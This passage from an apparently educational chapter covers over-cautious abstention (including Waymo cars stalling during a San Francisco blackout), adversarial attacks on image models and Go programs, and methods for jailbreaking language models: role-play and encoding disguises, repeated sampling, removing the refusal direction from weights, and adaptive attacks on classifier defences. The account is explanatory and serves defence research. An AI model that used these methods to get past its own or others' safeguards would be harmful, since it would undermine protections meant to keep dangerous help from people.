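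### The cost of needless caution

A system that falls back too readily is safe but not very useful. Kalai and colleagues measured this loss of usefulness in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table shows the results before and after this check as percentages of all questions. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

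| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

Gemini 3 Pro lost about 10 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 19 wrong ones, so roughly a third of the answers it withheld were right. For the other models, the share was between a fifth and a third. Under the abstention rule, Gemini's check is worth having if c is above about one third. A medical service would surely accept that trade, but someone brainstorming café names might not.

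Kalai and colleagues propose stating c in the question so that a model can adjust. The four models they tested abstained more as c rose. But when c was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored worse without the consistency check than they would have by abstaining on every question.

Smaller models may respond to the wording of an instruction and ignore the threshold c. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. With c at 0.75, adding a line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. When told to answer regardless, the models were right on 35–61% of questions, so they must have withheld many correct answers when they abstained 91% of the time. A high abstention rate is therefore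 poor evidence that a model abstains based on how likely it is to be right.

Better estimates can reduce both kinds of mistake. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, which leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the parts of the network most involved in deciding whether to answer was right about that decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models were, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

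### The San Francisco blackout

In all of these experiments, the fallback is always available and always has the same value. Neither condition held for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the company's service area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages.

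In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) described how the checks failed. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and ordinary congestion caused some of them.

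According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three of the stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

A staff large enough for independent problems can be far too small when the problems share a cause. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average about eight cars need help at once, and more than 20 need it less than 0.02% of the time, so 20 helpers would nearly always be enough. If a blackout raises that 1% to 20% for every car, about 166 need help at once. Waymo has not published how many people were answering requests that evening, but its *Advice not control* (2026) gives about 70 on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43.

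Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raised this possibility too, but also suggested that the queue may have been poorly managed, which could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have to free particular cars first. Waymo's own account supports the explanation that the queue was overloaded. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

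In the abstention rule, the value of the fallback, c, fell during the evening because dozens of cars waiting at junctions can close a district to ambulances, whereas one is only a nuisance. The threshold for driving on should have fallen too, but a car that considers only its own junction cannot make that adjustment. The operator can, because a sudden rise in similar requests is evidence of a shared cause. Waymo has since added alerts for such surges. A company director explained at a hearing covered in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that Waymo can also tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights need not send requests.

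### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A wrong answer would mislead, and the user can look elsewhere | The user loses some correct answers |
| Ask | One missing fact would settle the matter, and somebody knows it | Nobody replies in time |
| Act reversibly | The system can undo the action, and errors soon come to light | The effects spread before anyone notices |
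| Hand over | A more capable person or system is free to take the task | Too many tasks arrive at once, or the helper errs |
| Stop | Standing still is safe for everyone nearby | The stopped system blocks others |

Asking makes sense when it improves the odds by more than the penalty for the interruption or delay. In the earlier example, with p = 0.6 and c = 0.8, suppose asking the user would raise the chance of success to 0.95, with a penalty of 0.05 for the interruption. Asking is then worth 0.90, more than either acting or abstaining. If a long queue pushes the penalty for waiting above 0.15, abstaining is better.

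Errors are less harmful when the system can undo them, so it can act with less confidence. If being able to undo a mistake raises the value of an error from 0 to 0.6, the threshold for acting drops from 0.8 to (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, and acting is now right at p = 0.6. A software agent can often make its mistakes reversible by working on a copy of a database, but it cannot recall an email.

A system that hands over to a helper relies on the helper's judgement. All seven companies that replied to an inquiry by US senator Ed Markey said their cars would ignore dangerous remote advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) points out that a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. None of the companies disclosed how often remote helpers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so outsiders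 cannot tell how heavily the cars depend on them.

Stopping is the easiest fallback to build, so designers may treat it as safe even where it isn't. Smith has argued for years that the engineering standard for automated driving should set minimum requirements for a safe resting state. In Smith's view, if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably does not deserve the standard's label for cars that need no human to take over. A car that gets no reply within a set time could instead pull over and park where it blocks nobody, as Waymo eventually told its fleet to do.

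## Small deliberate changes that mislead a model

A fallback works only if the system has some sign that its output may be wrong, and an adversarial example can remove that sign. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered pictures of handwritten digits so that a neural network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily.

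### The attack as an optimisation problem

Whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss, an attacker changes the input to raise it. For an image x with the right label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

max ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where i runs over the pixel values and ε is the attacker's budget. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps, which is hard to see. A limit on the largest single change is called an ℓ∞ limit. Some studies use an ℓ2 limit instead, which restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker minimises the loss for that answer.

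The problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and answers "cat" if the score is positive. The change δ shifts the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Each term is at most ε|wᵢ|, and reaches that value when δᵢ has the size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore

ε Σ |wᵢ|

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and each value can change by up to ε = 8/255, the score can shift by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. If the classifier converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, that shift can take it from 92% confidence that the picture shows a cat to 92% confidence that it does not.

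Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is ε × 0.05 × √3,072, or about 0.09, which is about 55 times smaller than the shift from a deliberate attack. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

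### Single-step and repeated attacks

A neural network isn't linear, but the slope of its loss at x can stand in for w. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes one step of full size:

x + ε sign(∇ₓℓ)

The attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓℓ as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. This requires white-box access.

The slope at x describes the loss only near x, so a single long step can fail to increase the loss. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, gives error rates of about 63–69% for single-step attacks on ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget made very little difference.

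Repeated attacks take many short steps and recompute the slope after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓℓ))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested single-step and multi-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained to resist attack. Its accuracy was 56.1% after a single step, 50.0% after seven shorter steps and 45.8% after twenty.

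They also ran the repeated attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and nearly all runs ended with a similar loss. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better. A few isolated points with far higher loss could still exist.

### Transfer to other models and to physical objects

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can develop an adversarial example on a different model and submit it to the target. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are. The seven-step attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier from 87.3% on unaltered images to 50.0% when it used the classifier's own weights, and to 64.2% when it used a separately trained copy. When the copy had received only ordinary training, accuracy fell only to 86.0%.

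Transfer works against commercial chatbots that accept images. These chatbots typically use an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into numbers for the language model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images until a group of publicly available encoders processed them as pictures of something else. They then submitted the images to leading models of spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get models to misidentify people or overlook sexual content, and succeeded 22–100% of the time across six models.

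In one example, a user shows a chatbot a slightly altered picture of a drug that can harm a fetus and asks whether the drug is safe in pregnancy. The chatbot answers that it generally is. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because the error comes from misreading the picture, not from disobeying instructions.

An attack can mislead people even if it changes only what the model perceives. For example, an attacker can take an image of a headline about a billionaire's death, alter it so that a chatbot perceives a photograph of Elon Musk, and ask who it is. The chatbot answers "Elon Musk", and readers who see the headline wrongly conclude that he has died. This works even though a chatbot with access to the news will not announce that Musk has died, whatever picture it receives.

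Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a basic technique from 2016, so their figures are a lower bound on what attackers can do. For comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* cites a 22% success rate for altered images against Google's Bard in 2023, though on a different task. Attacks are also becoming easier to run. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes one that greatly reduces the memory and time required by computing gradients only through the image encoder and skipping the much larger language model.

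A physical object is harder to use, because a camera captures it from changing angles and in changing light, and an alteration that works in one photograph may fail in the next. Attackers therefore maximise the average loss over many simulated views. Athalye and colleagues used this method to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Zhang and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, a conspicuous sticker often works just as well. The alteration needs to be subtle mainly when a person will look at the same image as the model.

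### Why models have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small deliberate changes because they behave almost linearly. Designers choose near-linear components to make networks easier to train, but many tiny changes to an input can then add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear classifier. This explains why a single gradient step is often enough to mislead a model and why simple linear models are vulnerable too.

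*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by counting how many of a ReLU network's linear regions lie between an image and its altered version. The two images were in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The network is therefore not strictly linear around each image, but the small changes can still add up if the slope varies along the way without changing sign.

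Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the data. In their account, photographs contain patterns that help predict the label, but people cannot see these patterns and small changes can reverse them. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, including these.

The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from an experiment in which researchers altered images so that a classifier put them in the wrong class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on an obvious picture of a dog. The new network still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the invisible alterations must have contained some real information about cats. This also explains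 why alterations that mislead one model often mislead another, since models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile patterns.

Researchers still disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a truly useful feature should let a network learn good general representations of images on its own. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial examples don't use such features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Those examples should transfer poorly to other models.

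A third explanation comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the noisy versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph wrong, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of the 3,072 values. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy versions are within 2.33σ of an error, which is far less than the distance of about 55σ that the noise itself moves the photograph. Errors can therefore be rare yet close to most inputs, whatever the classifier has learned.

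This argument does not explain why separately trained models make the same mistake on the same altered image. Those shared mistakes are the main reason to take the fragile-features explanation seriously. The two explanations are compatible, because geometry limits how far an input can be from the nearest error and the training data influence what that error is.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defence in practice is to train on attacked examples. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a min-max problem:

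min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. It has to repeat the attack for every batch because each adjustment changes the model.

If the inner step uses a weak attack, training can fail to protect the network against stronger ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on single-step attacks with ε = 12/255 classified 80% of ordinary images correctly, but none under a stronger set of attacks. The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against strong attacks put every image in the same class.

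Adversarial training requires much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture. When only models with the same architecture were compared, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

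The standard scoreboard is RobustBench, which tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. These are some of its results for ε = 8/255, as of April 2026:

| Model | Test set | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (best result) | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
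| Best result | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench's main table and the last row from its CIFAR-100 table. Progress against attacks has been slow. Bartoldson and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed their model first in June 2026. Without attacks, ordinary classifiers label nearly all CIFAR-10 images correctly.

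With current methods, more computing power will not close the gap between models and humans. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model with 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller models to see how robustness grows with scale, and extrapolated that reaching human performance, about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That would take 25,000 of the leading chips of the time around 3,000 years.

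The target is 90% rather than 100% because the attack sometimes changes the picture too much. In a small study, people also got about 10% of the attacked images "wrong", because a small, blurry horse may no longer look like a horse after each pixel's value has changed by up to eight steps, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only right answer.

Another limit is that the model learns to resist changes of the size used in training, but a real attacker can make larger ones. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the size used in its training.

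### A guaranteed radius

Testing can show only that certain attacks failed. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, give it many copies of the image with different Gaussian noise added, and return the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

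R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with p, whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change δ. Moving the image by δ towards this boundary lowers the probability of the original answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how the network works.

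In practice, one has to estimate p by running the classifier on many noisy copies of each image. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unattacked images, and for 12% at a radius of 3.0, with 44% accuracy on unattacked images. These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 can move 1,000 pixels by eight steps each, but an attack that moves every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by four steps has a length of about 6, twice the larger radius.

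### Why so many defences failed

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Most defences did well in their inventors' tests but failed against an adaptive attack, which takes account of how the defence works.

A common reason defences fail is that they hide the gradient without removing the model's errors. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value before classifying the image. A very small change usually disappears in the rounding, so the measured gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it can't make progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there, and then usually finds adversarial examples as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used techniques of this kind to defeat seven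 of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year.

Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests, but the tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose inventors had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. To measure a defence correctly, its inventor has to find its worst weakness, but has little reason to keep looking after a few attacks have failed.

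Standard tests such as AutoAttack are useful but can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a method on RobustBench, had 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would be the record for that dataset. Its accuracy fell to 73.10% under a further attack that replaced part of the defence with a smoother approximation.

In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had thought impossible. They gave the agents the papers and code for 51 defences and asked them to produce working attacks. The best agent broke 21% of the defences. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so new defences will probably face competent automated attacks soon after publication.

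The same caution applies to defences for models that accept images and text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that adversarial training made such a model worse on both ordinary and attacked images if it used a standard image encoder. Starting instead with an encoder that had already undergone large-scale adversarial training raised accuracy on questions about attacked images by an average of 11.7% over earlier defences, and adversarial training of the whole model then added 4.3%.

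They also tried randomly transforming each image before a standard model processed it. Performance under attack rose from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models. The attackers in this test had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations. An attacker who knew about them could optimise over many random transformations, as attackers do for physical objects, so this result is weak evidence of security.

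### Superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go are evidence that these weaknesses will not disappear as models become more capable. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games.

The attacking program won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Typically, it got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the trick and beat superhuman programs without computer help. The attack also worked against other Go programs that it had not been trained on, and KataGo's underlying weakness remained after adversarial training against it.

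*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three attempts to defend KataGo against the attack. The researchers trained it on hand-made positions containing the attack, alternated many rounds of training between attacker and defender, and replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer, which has a very different structure. The transformer also reached superhuman strength, though it learned more slowly and played worse for the same amount of computing. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

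Some objections to the image benchmarks don't apply to Go. Every move is legal, so nobody has to choose a value for ε, and the rules settle who won, so there are no doubtful labels. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and strong players rarely build such a ring against each other, so its training did little to correct its judgement of those positions, even as it became strong in ordinary games.

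## Prompts that defeat a language model's refusals

KataGo played badly in positions that its training had rarely covered, and a language model's refusals can fail for a similar reason. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests in the forms they can think of, and attackers look for a form that the training didn't cover.

### How a model learns to refuse

No line of code in a language model checks whether a request is forbidden. A refusal is ordinary output, a series of tokens such as "I can't help with that", and the model produces it only if those tokens are likely enough. Given a prompt x, the probability of a refusal made up of tokens r₁ to rₘ is

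P(refusal | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(rₘ | x, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

Training makes a language model more likely to refuse harmful prompts. Developers include refusals among the example answers for fine-tuning, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback they reward a refusal more than a harmful answer. They also train the model to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, because otherwise it would refuse those too.

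Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which every word of the prompt can strengthen or weaken. Pretraining covers far more languages, codes and writing styles than refusal training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it has rarely been trained to refuse. Training also rewards the model for following instructions, and a cleverly worded prompt can make that tendency stronger than the tendency to refuse.

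Refusal training alone does little against determined attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons and kept only those that worked on a model without refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had that training, still answered 86% of them.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal in 13 open-weight models depended on one direction in the space of the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Erasing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing and did little damage to their other abilities.

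### Families of jailbreak

Many jailbreaks disguise the purpose of a request by presenting it as fiction or role-play, or by starting with innocent questions and escalating over many turns. Others hide the request itself by encoding it, putting it in an image or splitting it into parts that look harmless separately. A very long prompt can also work if it contains many examples of an assistant complying, because the model tends to continue the pattern.

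Disguising a request to get past a model's refusals can make the answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell to 49% under one attack that split up the question and disguised the answer, and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who succeeds this way may therefore receive bad advice, but the difference between the two scores suggests that better disguises exist.

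Attackers can also automate the search for such prompts. A program proposes prompts, scores the target model's replies, then alters the most promising prompts and tries again. Some programs use gradients to choose the alterations, as in attacks on images, but text is harder to search because it changes in whole tokens. One well-known gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of 20 tokens. Newer methods use a second language model to write and revise the prompts.

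### Why repetition matters

The simplest automated attack is to keep trying. Chatbots choose tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. If each attempt has a chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a model's refusals, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000. A model that refuses a harmful request 99 times out of 100 therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can ask 1,000 times.

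Measured success rates usually rise more slowly at high n, because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Sharma and colleagues' testers submitted over 30 successful reports for the easiest of ten questions and four for the hardest. Suppose the chance p varies between requests with density 99(1 − p)⁹⁸, which still averages 1%. The expected share of requests answered after n attempts is then

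n / (n + 99)

This gives 50% after 100 attempts and 91% after 1,000. The easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are mostly hard.

Hughes and colleagues measured such a curve in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) by submitting many randomly altered versions of each request. With 10,000 versions per request, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of n, the number of versions. The varied-chance formula also produces this pattern, since −log(n/(n + 99)) is close to 99/n when n is large. Under a single fixed chance, the negative logarithm would fall exponentially.

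Real attempts aren't independent either. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and a developer who closes accounts after several suspicious requests can end the attempts early.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added separate classifiers that can block a conversation even if the main model fails to refuse. Sharma and colleagues trained them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals.

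A language model without refusal training wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also used a model to generate further attacks and added harmless conversations written by contractors. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the constitution and generate new training data.

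One classifier reads the user's input. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of a guarded model, and about 183 of them took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks, none of the 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial service.

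They then trained cheaper classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. These classifiers reduced the success rate of the automated attempts from 86% to under 5%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Some of the attempts used techniques the classifiers had not been trained on, but no people had tried to break this version.

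In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a guarded model answer eight questions it was meant to refuse. Within about a week, four participants had succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues found that the two original classifiers shared a weakness, because neither judged the answer in light of the prompt. Attackers could scatter a request across a long document, or have the model use innocuous code words that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

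This improved protection but cost half as much again to run, so they put a cheap classifier in front to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the cheap stage is a linear probe, which computes

σ(w·h + b)

where h holds the numbers inside the protected model at the current token, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has already computed h, so the probe is almost free. For a model with 27 billion weights, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system decides on a weighted average of the two scores.

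In the table, a flaw is serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Compute, relative to the original | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
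| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well measured, but the improvement in security is less certain because the flaw rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. At the original rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have found 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours. Participants in a separate bounty programme for the earlier two-stage version also found none, but experts working outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that ends without a break is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand a better-equipped attacker.

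### Published defences under adaptive attack

Most developers of jailbreak defences test them on fixed collections of old attacks. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that these attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported rates near zero.

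Two of the twelve defences were mainly aimed at jailbreaks. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt to discourage harmful answers, and an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers trains the protected model on examples of attacks, and the same attack method beat it every time. As with images, training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones.

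The other ten defenses mostly protect against hostile text from third parties. Four of them are filters with a purpose similar to that of Anthropic's classifiers. Three of these let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. At least three of the four were small models, and the attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues did not test Constitutional Classifiers, so their results give reason to doubt untested filters but don't measure how well Anthropic's work.

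In a competition with more than 500 people, the human attackers together succeeded at every task in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded at 69% of them. The reverse is true of attacks on image models, where simple programs easily beat people. A developer who tests only with automated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that a creative person would find.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Measuring how much effort each break requires is more useful for comparing defences that all fail eventually.

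### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compares the effort needed to jailbreak two systems released six months apart. For the older system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The newer one required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

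The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The two jailbreaking times it reported are for one of the best-defended subjects, and the same model was often much easier to break on other subjects. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences. A capable model can be easier to attack, for instance if it can decode text that the weaker classifier monitoring it cannot.

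*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports on automated attacks against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful aims. All three models resisted most attacks, and simple disguises rarely worked any more. Most of the successful attacks revised their prompts after each reply. Newer versions were not always more robust than older ones.

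### Fable 5 and the release pause

Jailbreaks became a matter of national security policy in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards were meant to block help with serious hacking. Only a few trusted organisations received Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

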